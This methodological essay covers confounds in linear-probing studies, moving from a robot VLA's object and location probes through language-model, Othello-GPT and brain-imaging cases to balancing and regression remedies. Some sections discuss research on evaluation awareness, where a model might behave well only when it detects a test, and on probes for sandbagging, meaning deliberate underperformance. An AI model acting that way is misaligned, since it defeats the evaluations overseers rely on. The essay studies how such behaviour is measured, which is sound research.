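The fuller design works mainly because leaving out one of the six layouts still leaves every object in every location at least once in the training set. The object probe is trained on the bottle, the can and the orange each on the left, in the middle and on the right, so it gains nothing from the location. In a noise-free additive code, the probe decodes the object however large the location part is, and the comparison between α and β no longer matters.

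Leaving out one layout still unbalances the training set, as in the 36-cell design. With the club's actual episode counts and equal label weighting, a probe that reads only the location scores 0% on the target object in each of the six folds, and one that reads only the object scores 0% on the target location.

The imbalance therefore puts the probes at a disadvantage, and noise would make them rely slightly on the wrong variable, so the imbalance cannot explain ETHRC's high scores.

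The imbalance would matter more if the scores had been mediocre, because a score near 33% would be hard to interpret. Training on one of the two Latin squares and testing on the other avoids this problem, because a probe that reads only the location then scores a third. This holds even if some cells have more episodes than others, as long as the researcher averages the accuracies of the individual cells.

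ETHRC has 48 episodes for one square and 46 for the other, so the club could run this test on its existing recordings. The training set would be smaller, with three layouts instead of five.

### What an accuracy of 0.998 rules out

The target's location cannot explain the object probe's 0.998, because a probe relying on location alone would have scored 0%. The probe also cannot have memorised which activations go with which complete layout, because it had never seen the test layout. The activations therefore contain something that distinguishes the three target objects and doesn't depend on where they are, and to that extent ETHRC's correction is sound.

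That something may be the name in the prompt, because the same three prompts appear in training and testing whichever layout is left out. The text tokens alone give 0.986, as expected if the name were still readable at the end of System 2.

Such a score can have very little bearing on what the robot does. One of the models that Jiang and colleagues probed with near-perfect accuracy was GR00T N1.7, the next version of this model. When they changed the instruction in a LIBERO-Object scene to name a different object, the robot went for the newly named object in 1.3% of trials and for the old one in 96.5%.

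In every layout, ETHRC's robot picked up each of the three objects at least three times when the prompt named it, so the prompt must have affected its choice. In ETHRC's earlier tests, the same model picked up a Coke can in all 20 episodes with the normal prompt and in none of 10 without a prompt. But when told "don't pick the coke can", it picked up the can in seven of 10 episodes, and ETHRC judged the other three to be ordinary failures. This suggests that the model reacts to the object's name and largely ignores the rest of the sentence. If so, it may not distinguish the target object from the object named in the prompt.

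The perfect score on image tokens doesn't rule out the name either, and it could also come from the arm's position. ETHRC sampled time steps from the whole episode and kept only successful episodes, in which the arm ends up at the target. In a late frame, a probe could identify the target as the object next to the gripper. This would be information about the object, but it would come from images of the robot carrying out its choice.

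The same applies to the location probe. Its score of 0.964 cannot come from the prompt alone, since a probe using only the object's name would have scored 0%. The activations must therefore contain information from the image, but that information could be the position of the arm. Using only the first time step would largely avoid this problem, but it would discard three quarters of the data.

ETHRC's *Latent Representation Analysis in Hierarchical VLAs*, the overview of these experiments, lists the study as a "first result" and the rerun under other prompts as still to come. If the arm is already next to the bottle and the prompt is changed to ask for the orange, a probe that tracks the prompt should output "orange", while one that tracks the scene should output "bottle". This test would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the arm's position, but it would not separate the object's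 name from the model's choice of target.

Instructions that name a place instead of an object could do that, but this model may not be able to follow them. When ETHRC instructed it to move the gripper to a corner of the workspace, it succeeded in all 10 episodes for the bottom right, the only corner that appears in its training data. It succeeded only once in a total of 30 episodes for the other three corners. Picking up "the object on the left" is a different task, though, and may be easier.

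## Where else has crossing the stimuli overturned a probing result?

ETHRC's correction concerns a single robot model. Researchers have had similar trouble with language models, a model of a board game, and brain scans. A fuller comparison showed that the first conclusion was wrong in some of these cases, but in others the correction went further than its data supported.

### Do larger models notice tests more?

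A language model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several have tried to measure it with probes. They record activations for prompts that suggest a test and for prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Next, they project onto this direction the activations for 400 other prompts, half of each kind, from the Situational Awareness Dataset benchmark. If the projections differ between the two kinds of prompt, the area under the ROC curve moves away from 0.5. The researchers do this at every layer and report the best result.

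*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Scores rose with size, and the paper concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each model family and found no steady rise. In Qwen 2.5, the area under the ROC curve was 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.79 at 3 billion, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models got larger.

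Prompts that suggest a test can be worded in many ways. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical task text after each description. The table gives the scores of four Qwen 2.5 models, as distances from 0.5, for three pairs that share the same test description, in which human supervisors watch a trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

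| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Each correlation covers only four models, so one model can largely determine it. The −0.82, for example, comes almost entirely from the smallest model, because the other three have nearly the same score. But when Noël computed the slopes separately from two halves of the 400 benchmark prompts, the two sets correlated at 0.78, so the slopes do not simply reflect which prompts were in the benchmark.

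Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2 and again found both positive and negative correlations. But on OLMo-2, 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation, so a researcher who picked one pair at random would usually have found that larger models score higher.

The method is sensitive to wording because its direction is e_i − f_j, where e_i is the average activation with test description i and f_j is the average with description j of ordinary use. With only one pair of descriptions, the idea of a test always comes with the same words. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to a part that all pairs share, 40% to the particular test description and 32% to the particular description of ordinary use. Averaging over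 the 36 pairs would keep the shared part and shrink the rest, just as averaging over layouts removes the location from the robot's object averages. Some of the rest would remain, because six descriptions of each kind are a small sample of the possible ones.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to wording, because both of their correlations lie inside the range. This shows only that wording could have caused the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues probably used the same wording as Manek, since both describe a set of 203 contrasting prompts from the same source, but the two studies tested different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. They report in an appendix that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size.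 Manek found the same, so the two studies largely agree on Qwen 2.5. Noël acknowledges that their slopes were never directly comparable.

Noël tested some of both studies' claims using their released data. Trying every layer and keeping the best raises a score even when there is no real signal. After Noël subtracted an estimate of this gain, the correlation in Chaudhary and colleagues' data fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so their result holds up under that check. Manek had reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in the worst case, so its position is too uncertain to show such a shift.

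The 400 scoring prompts, which Noël's design did not cross with anything, are a more serious problem. The "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.993. Noël also flipped labels at random in Manek's released contrast set and rebuilt the directions. For four Qwen models, these meaningless directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores.

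Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, but a model can detect that a question is multiple choice without having memorised it. Manek's probes worked best in the first few layers of the two largest Qwen models, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. Vocabulary seems a simpler explanation for this than Manek's suggestion that larger models encode the context more abstractly. To separate awareness from format, a researcher would need tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like multiple-choice questions.

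The original conclusion is therefore now only a claim about scores on one benchmark with one set of prompts. Noël criticizes the measurement and leaves open whether models represent that they are being tested.

### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 problems from each of three datasets to the language model Qwen3-14B. LogiQA 2.0 supplied deductive problems, in which the answer follows from given premises. ARC-Challenge supplied science questions, which they counted as inductive because the answers generalise from observed patterns. αNLI supplied abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of two observations. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

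Each of the three types of reasoning came from a single dataset, and the datasets differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. A probe could therefore tell the types apart even if the model didn't represent the reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove from the activations everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

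The drop doesn't support that conclusion. "Deductive" and "from LogiQA" label the same 250 problems, so removing the difference between datasets also removes the difference between types of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to about 33% even if the activations had encoded the type of reasoning perfectly and the format not at all. Similarly, if the robot's milk had always been on the left, subtracting the average of the "left" episodes would also have removed the information about the milk.

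Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but this would leave the differences in vocabulary and subject. Their own results show that these differences are enough for the probe to succeed, since it still scored almost perfectly with only the two four-option datasets. Another of their checks looks faulty, because they report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. It should score 66.7%, since two options always mean αNLI and a guess between the other two datasets is right half the time.

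They also offer two pieces of evidence that don't depend on the regression. First, they compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. They consider this close to chance and a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred problems the standard error is about two percentage points, so 42.5% is well above chance, although the format may explain that too. Second, they pushed the activations from one type's average towards another's while the model wrote its answer. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The difference is about one problem out of at most 15, so the experiment can't rule out an effect.

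The evidence no longer supports the claim that the model separates types of reasoning, but nobody has shown the claim to be false. A researcher could test it better with a crossed set, in which deductive, inductive and abductive problems each appear in all three formats (nine cells). They could then train the probe on two formats and test it on the third. Sahoo and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the three types share one format.

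*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* comes closer to filling in the missing cells for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A model that sandbags has often been prompted to, or mentions the plan in its written reasoning, so a probe can succeed by detecting that text. The paper tests models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.51 for these models, compared with 0.89 for unfiltered data. For biased answers, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. The probes had evidently relied heavily on the text, although a model trained to sandbag may also represent sandbagging differently from one instructed to do it.

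### Truth and the word "not"

Truth probes are an older case, in which adding negated statements exposed a weakness that the first design had missed. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as correct and incorrect claims about which country a city is in. The probes often transferred to statements on other subjects, which suggested a general direction for truth, but they transferred less reliably to negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), tested earlier truth probes on simple negations and found that they failed too.

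Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, an activation is approximately

x = μ + τg + τph.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g represents truth in both kinds of statement. The vector h represents the interaction between truth and negation, so its contribution changes sign when the statement is negated.

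| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Oslo is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Oslo is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the statement mentions Oslo and Norway together. So h could represent how well the two names fit together, regardless of what the statement claims about them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a similar feature, one that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

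In affirmative statements τ and τp are identical, and a probe trained only on those points along g + h. A true negated statement differs from μ by g − h, so the probe gives it the score

(g + h)·(g − h) = |g|² − |h|².

This is the α² − β² rule from the robot's two mirrored layouts. If h is longer than g, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true, even though g is present. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the h parts cancel, and the average for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2g.

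Bürger and colleagues found this two-part pattern in four language models, and their classifier, trained on both affirmative and negated statements, distinguished true from false with 94% accuracy. The first conclusion now applies more narrowly, because the direction learned from affirmative statements was a mixture of the two parts. These models do have a general code for truth, contrary to the pessimistic reading of the failures. Marks and Tegmark had already recommended training on statements together with their opposites.

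Later work has qualified the claim that the truth direction is universal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that some models lack a truth direction that stays consistent under negation, and that more capable models tend to have a more consistent one. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested probes on conversations instead of single statements. The probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Crossing truth with negation had not separated truth from the position of the statement.

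### Black discs or my discs?

Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, compared with only 1.7% for nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer. Editing the activations using the nonlinear probes also changed which moves the network predicted. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

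Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, where "mine" means a disc that belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers identified about 99% of squares correctly. The labels suit the network's task because they allow the same rule for legal moves to apply to both players.

Colour is an interaction between ownership and turn:

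| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | White |
| Theirs | White | Black |

The table is a two-by-two Latin square, so each colour appears once in every row and column. If the activations encode ownership and turn additively, no linear probe can get the colour right in all four cells, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

This also roughly accounts for the linear probes' error rate. On average, a little over half of the 64 squares are occupied during a game. A probe that recognises empty squares but guesses the colour of every disc would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time.

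A researcher can't add the combinations missing from this square, because ownership and turn together determine colour. But the original games already contained both players' turns, and comparing them would have been enough to reveal the problem. A linear colour probe trained only on positions with black to move would treat "mine" as black, so it would get the colour of every disc wrong when white is to move. An accuracy of zero per cent is much more useful than a mediocre average across both turns, because it shows that the probe relies on a consistent signal whose meaning flips with the turn.

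Nanda and colleagues' result reversed the claim that the board representation was nonlinear, but strengthened the larger claim that the network represents the board at all.

### Rules and reaction times

In brain imaging, the confound may be something the experimenter can't set. In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) scanned people while they followed two different rules for responding to stimuli. A classifier appeared to decode the rule from regions of the prefrontal cortex, as in several earlier studies. A conventional analysis, which compares average activity under the two rules across people, found no difference.

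When an effect runs in opposite directions in different people, it cancels out in the conventional analysis but not in the classifier analysis. Suppose a brain region is more active when a task is difficult. One person finds rule A harder, so the region's signal is one standard deviation higher under A. Another person finds B harder by the same amount. The conventional analysis averages the two differences and gets zero. A classifier trained separately for each person averages 69% accuracy, because accuracy doesn't record which rule had the higher signal. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, gives the example of people who imagine apples and bananas. Someone who ate an apple that morning may find apples easier to imagine, and a region that responds to effort would then seem to represent fruit.

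Todd and colleagues used reaction time as a measure of difficulty. The two rules were equally difficult on average, but individual people were faster with one or the other. Controlling for each person's reaction times made the decoding result disappear. Todd and colleagues limited their criticism to claims that a brain region represents a particular kind of information. It doesn't affect claims that activity in a region predicts something, since these can be true even if the prediction relies on a confound.

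The region may still have encoded the rule even though the result vanished. If people respond more slowly when they find the rule harder to keep in mind, removing the effect of reaction time may also remove part of the rule's signal.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, compared two ways of removing reaction-time effects from their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on their rule decoding. They agreed that classifiers are more sensitive to confounds than conventional analyses are, but didn't think this was a reason to prefer conventional analyses. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* removed reaction-time effects separately for each person and still decoded the task from parietal cortex with 54.6% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. Accuracy was 49.6% in the auditory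 cortex, which should not have been involved.

*Frontoparietal Representations of Task Context Support the Flexible Control of Goal-Directed Cognition* (Waskom, Kumaran and colleagues, 2014) had the most carefully crossed design. Fifteen people compared pairs of shapes. One rule determined whether they attended to colour, shape or pattern, and another determined whether they answered "yes" when the two matched or differed. The experiment used all six combinations of the rules equally often. The attended features matched in half of the trials, evenly across the rules, and the "yes" and "no" buttons swapped between runs.

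After removing reaction time trial by trial, Waskom and colleagues decoded the attended feature from one part of the prefrontal cortex with 46% accuracy, where chance was about a third. The result was significant in 11 of the 15 people. They could not decode the match-or-differ rule, which did affect reaction time. People were 94 milliseconds slower when they had to answer "yes" to a difference, whereas the attended feature had no clear effect on speed. Either the prefrontal activity carried little information about the rule, or removing reaction time also removed that information.

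Todd and colleagues' objection therefore overturned the result in their own data but not in these three other studies. The same problem can arise with robots if a researcher trains a separate object probe for each of several VLAs and averages the accuracies. One model might take longer to reach the milk and another longer to reach the ketchup. Episode lengths would then balance across models, but each probe could still use them to tell the objects apart.

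### False positives and false negatives

The cases differ in the direction of the error and in how much of the first conclusion remains.

| Case | First conclusion | What the first design left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | It rises with model size | Other wordings of the prompts | Narrowed |
| Types of reasoning | The model separates three types | Each type in more than one format | Lost its support, still untested |
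| Truth | One direction marks truth | Negated statements | Narrowed, and a shared direction found |
| Othello-GPT | The board code is nonlinear | Whose turn it is | Reversed |
| Rules in the brain | Prefrontal cortex represents the rule | Each person's reaction times | Vanished in one dataset, held in three others |

In the reasoning and brain-imaging cases, the first design could make an absent variable look present, because the confound predicted the label in both the training and test data. The scoring prompts in the evaluation-awareness case have the same weakness. The Othello labels hid a variable that was present in a simple form, and the GR00T layouts probably did too.

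The truth probes made both errors with the same training set. A probe trained on affirmative statements scores well on affirmative statements even if it mostly detects which names go together, and it can fail on negated statements even though the activations contain a direction for truth. A confound in the training stimuli can therefore cause either error, depending on whether it still has the same relationship with the label in the test stimuli. A score well below chance on new combinations is a strong sign that this relationship has reversed.

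Corrections can also hide variables. Sahoo and colleagues' original test could have given a positive result because of a confound. After they removed dataset information from the activations, the test could not have detected a code for reasoning type even if one existed.

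## What can be done when some combinations are missing or unequal?

Discarding failed episodes can unbalance a set planned with equal numbers for every combination of object and location, because a robot fails at some combinations more often than at others. Suppose a researcher runs 250 episodes in each of the four milk-and-ketchup cells. The arm succeeds in 90% of episodes when the target is milk on the left or ketchup on the right, but in only 40% of the others. That leaves 225 episodes in each of the first two cells and 100 in each of the other two. Cramér's V rises from 0 to 0.38, and an object probe that uses only the location scores 69%.

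In the GR00T study, ETHRC kept three to six successful episodes for each combination of layout and target. This table shows the totals by target location.

| Target object | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Can | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Orange | 8 | 12 | 9 |

Cramér's V is only 0.07 here. Even if training and test episodes came from the same cells, a probe that used only location could average at most 37.5% accuracy across the three objects, compared with 33.3% by chance. The unequal numbers therefore did little harm in this study, mainly because the robot rarely failed.

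Keeping only successful episodes does far more damage when a robot fails often, as it does with swapped instructions. Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in 50 LIBERO-Object combinations. The world-action model FastWAM never completed the new task, so this filter would have left all 50 cells empty.

Filtering also changes which episodes remain within a cell. The model may encode the target more clearly when it succeeds, so the probe's accuracy on successes may not hold for failures. It is better to keep the failures and record the outcome as another variable. Episodes in which the arm picks up the wrong object are especially useful because the requested and grasped objects differ.

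### First frames and replayed states

The simplest remedy is to record activations at the first time step, before the arm moves. The researcher can then use every planned episode, whether or not it later succeeds.

This leaves only one activation vector per episode, and some may be duplicates. The vision-language part of a VLA normally produces the same activations for the same image and instruction, so six episodes with identical starts amount to one sample. The researcher has to shift the objects or the camera slightly between episodes.

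For later time steps, the researcher can save the camera image and the robot's joint positions, feed them to the frozen model once with each instruction, and record the activations. The robot doesn't carry out the resulting actions, so it doesn't have to be able to succeed at the new instructions. ETHRC's 376 saved time steps and three prompts would give 1,128 activation vectors, in which every arm position occurs equally often with every target. A probe that used only the image or the arm's position would be right exactly a third of the time.

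Jiang and colleagues used the same idea to measure how much an instruction affects a model's predicted action. They gave each model the same image with the original instruction and with a changed one, then compared the predicted actions layer by layer. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene and then the names of absent objects.

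Replaying late states can create pairings the model has probably never seen, such as an image of the gripper closing on the bottle with a request for the orange. If the probe fails there, the unfamiliar pairing may be the reason. The replayed versions of one state share an image, so they belong in the same fold.

### Frames from one episode

Robots act several times a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a researcher splits frames at random, most test frames have a near-copy in the training set. The probe can then succeed by recognising the episode.

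The choice of split determines what a probe's score means. Mahato and Ren (2026) show this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using a probe meant to detect that a robot is about to fail. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 normal episodes and 100 in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded one activation vector per time step and labelled a step positive if it was one of the last 15 before a logged failure. In the failed episodes with the rectangle, a linear probe at layer 16 reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, about chance.

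But the training and evaluation runs used the same tasks, saved initial states and random seed. A probe could therefore score well by matching a scene to one from training in which the robot failed. Holding out whole episodes would not prevent this, because an evaluation run can recreate a training episode. Mahato and Ren acknowledge the problem. They describe the 0.972 as evidence that the labels are separable in hindsight, and they recommend a test on new initial states and seeds. They did not run that test, so nobody knows how well the probe would score on it.

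Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.689 on failed episodes with a shifted camera image. This shows that the probe was not merely detecting the black rectangle. The drop doesn't measure the size of the leak, however, because the disturbance had changed while the initial states still matched. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so there were no positive examples and the score was undefined.

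Elapsed time is another possible explanation. The positive steps come just before a failure, and some episodes fail only because they run out of time. If all the failures had been timeouts at the same step limit, a probe that tracked only elapsed time would have scored 1.0. Comparing failed and successful episodes at the same time step would control for this.

| Held out together | Still shared with the training set | Possible source of a high score |
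|---|---|---|
| Single frames | The rest of the episode | Near-copies of the test frame |
| Whole episodes | Initial states | A scene the probe has already seen |
| Initial states | Layouts | The arrangement of the objects |
| Whole layouts | Wording of the instructions | The name of the target |

Researchers have measured this kind of inflation in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In one widely used dataset, ten people each saw 72 images, 12 from each of six categories, 72 times per image. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, found that 18 of 19 papers using the dataset had trained and tested their classifiers on responses to the same images. Kilgallen and colleagues trained each classifier, then tested it both on new responses to the training images and on responses to images it had never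 seen. They also sorted the images into 12 meaningless categories, each with one image from every real category.

| Categories | Classifier | Chance | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real | Linear (LDA) | 16.7% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Six real | Neural network (ADCNN) | 16.7% | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Twelve meaningless | Linear (LDA) | 8.3% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Twelve meaningless | Neural network (ADCNN) | 8.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |

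For the eight classifiers from the affected papers, testing on familiar images raised accuracy on the real categories by 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points, but most of the real signal remained when they were tested on new images. On the meaningless categories, the network scored more than twice the chance level on familiar images and only at chance on new ones. In Kilgallen and colleagues' results, the network's lead over the linear classifier shrinks from 11.4 to 8.0 points, which is less drastic than their statement that the later papers' advances over the original study appear to vanish.

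The meaningless categories would also be a good test for robot data. The researcher gives all the frames in an episode the same random object label and runs the whole analysis unchanged. If the average score over many random labellings is above chance, the split is leaking. The leak could well be larger than in EEG, because consecutive frames resemble each other more than two brain responses recorded minutes apart.

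Even with a clean split, similar frames make a result look more certain than it is. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, decoded the positions of mice in a maze from neurons recorded every 40 milliseconds. In one example, the decoder's errors stayed correlated for 46 time points, about 1.8 seconds, so Chen and Ma's team multiplied the variance of the accuracy by 46. For robots, resampling whole episodes, as Mahato and Ren recommend, is an easier way to compute confidence intervals.

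### Equalising the cells after recording

When the episodes already exist and the cells are unequal, the researcher can subsample. The 1,000 milk-and-ketchup episodes, for example, include 400 in each of the two common cells and 100 in each of the two rare ones. Subsampling randomly keeps 100 from every cell and discards the other 600 episodes. Because the result depends on which episodes remain, the researcher should repeat the draw and average the scores. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* did this 100 times, with trials balanced for task rule and direction of response.

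Reweighting keeps all the episodes but weights each one by the inverse of its cell's size, so a rare episode counts four times as much as a common one. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 640 episodes, compared with 400 after subsampling. For ETHRC's data, subsampling to three per cell would keep 54 of the 94 episodes, while reweighting would give an effective sample size of about 88.

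Reweighting can lose its effect when the probe separates the training data perfectly, which is easy with 2,048 numbers per activation and a few hundred examples. Multiplying an example's loss by four is nearly the same as subtracting log 4 from its margin. The margins keep growing as training continues, so that constant stops mattering. Stopping early or penalising large weights preserves some of the effect of reweighting. Oversampling, which duplicates the rare episodes, has the same weakness. The duplicates must also stay in the training set, because a copy in the test set would be another leak.

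Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) compared subsampling and oversampling on real data in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*. They predicted binge drinking from brain scans, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. With either method, sex or site alone predicted drinking no better than chance. But subsampling removed 100 to 250 training examples, and the prediction from brain scans was no longer significant, whereas it was significant with oversampling. This suggests that the result disappeared because the training set was smaller, not because the confound was removed.

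Subsampling can also raise accuracy. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) decoded gender from brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. They removed people from the sample until gender and brain size were no longer significantly correlated. Accuracy did not fall as expected, even though the classifier could no longer rely on brain size.

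To find out why, they trained a classifier on the people they had kept and tested it on the people they had removed. It did worse on the removed people than on held-out people from the kept group, so the procedure had mostly removed people who were hard to classify. Their clearest demonstration is the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets, which shows that the bias can occur but not how large it usually is. But they report the same effect in the brain scans.

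Brain size varies continuously, so there are no cells to equalise and the procedure has to pick individuals. With a robot's discrete cells, the researcher can remove episodes at random within each cell. The remaining episodes are then a fair sample of that cell, so this bias shouldn't arise. Filtering for success can still introduce it, because that removes the episodes in which the model did badly.

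### Regressing out the confound

Confound regression keeps every episode and changes the activations. For each number in the activation vector, the researcher fits a regression that predicts it from the confound, then subtracts the prediction:

β = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX,  X′ = X − Cβ.

Each row of X is one activation vector. C has a column of ones and a column for the confound, such as +1 for left and −1 for right. With two locations, this is the same as subtracting the average "left" activation from each "left" episode's activation, and likewise for "right".

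Suppose the object contributes +u for milk and −u for ketchup, and the location contributes +v for left and −v for right. Since 80% of the "left" episodes have milk as the target, their average is 0.6u + v. The average for "right" is −0.6u − v.

| Cell | Episodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, left | 400 | u + v | 0.4u |
| Milk, right | 100 | u − v | 1.6u |
| Ketchup, left | 100 | −u + v | −1.6u |
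| Ketchup, right | 400 | −u − v | −0.4u |

The location part is gone, but 60% of the object part in the 800 common episodes is gone too, and the noise is as large as before. In general, the object part in the common cells shrinks to 1 − V of its original size. The next table shows the effect on an object probe if u has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Cramér's V | Episodes in the common cells | Object probe after regression |
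|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The activations encode the object equally well in every row. Regressing out the confound removes most of the real signal when the confound and the label nearly coincide, and all of it when they coincide completely, as happened in the study of reasoning types.

A researcher can avoid some of this loss by estimating the effect of location separately for each object. For both milk and ketchup, left minus right is 2v. Subtracting only +v for left or −v for right leaves the object part intact. But the estimate depends heavily on the rare combinations, and it assumes that location has the same effect on both objects.

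The result depends on which episodes the researcher uses to fit the regression. Snoek and colleagues first fitted it to the whole dataset before cross-validation, and accuracy fell significantly below chance in some cases. Fitting to the whole dataset makes the correlation between each feature and the confound exactly zero across that dataset. If the confound almost matches the label, each feature's correlation with the label is also close to zero. If that correlation is slightly positive in the training part, it must then be slightly negative in the test part, so the classifier's answers tend to be wrong. The bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and label.

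The bias disappeared when β was estimated from the training part of each fold and used to correct both parts. The 2019 version of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* concludes that this was the only method tested that appeared to control for confounds appropriately. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which decoded sex with brain size and age as confounds, also found that regression within folds gave scores closer to performance on new data. Results were mixed when the new data came from a different dataset or had a different distribution of confounds.

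Their conclusion doesn't hold for every probe. Rane and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still predict a confound from the corrected brain scans, because ordinary regression removes only linear effects. A simple check is to train the same kind of probe to predict location from the corrected activations. If that probe beats chance, the object probe's score may still be too high. If a robot study has enough episodes in every cell, random subsampling seems safer, because it leaves the activations unchanged.

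Adding the confound to the probe's inputs does not correct for it. Including a confound in an ordinary regression changes the coefficients of the other variables, which researchers then interpret, but a probing study reports accuracy. As Snoek and colleagues explain, an extra input that predicts the label can only help the model fit, and the accuracy doesn't show which input was responsible.

Regression can have very different effects depending on which of two correlated variables is corrected for. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, predicted people's grip strength from several kinds of brain scan. The predictions explained 11 to 54% of the variation in strength, but at most 7.5% after correction for sex. When they instead predicted sex, correction for strength reduced accuracy from 68–93% to 57–69%. The scans evidently contained more information about sex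 that was independent of strength than information about strength that was independent of sex. But because men are on average much stronger than women, the correction for sex may also have removed real information about strength.

*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) used brain activity during training to predict which participants would later act out of habit. The confound came from the participants' own behaviour, as it often does with robots, because the habitual group sped up less during training. The researchers therefore regressed out each person's response rate and how fast it rose. The classifier still reached 62.7% accuracy with two groups of almost equal size, and an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 in 36 new people.

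### Matching episodes

Matching works for continuous variables and doesn't require fitting a model of their effects. For each frame where milk is the target, the researcher looks for one where ketchup is the target and the gripper is about the same distance from it, then drops frames without a match. The object probe can then no longer use that distance to distinguish milk from ketchup.

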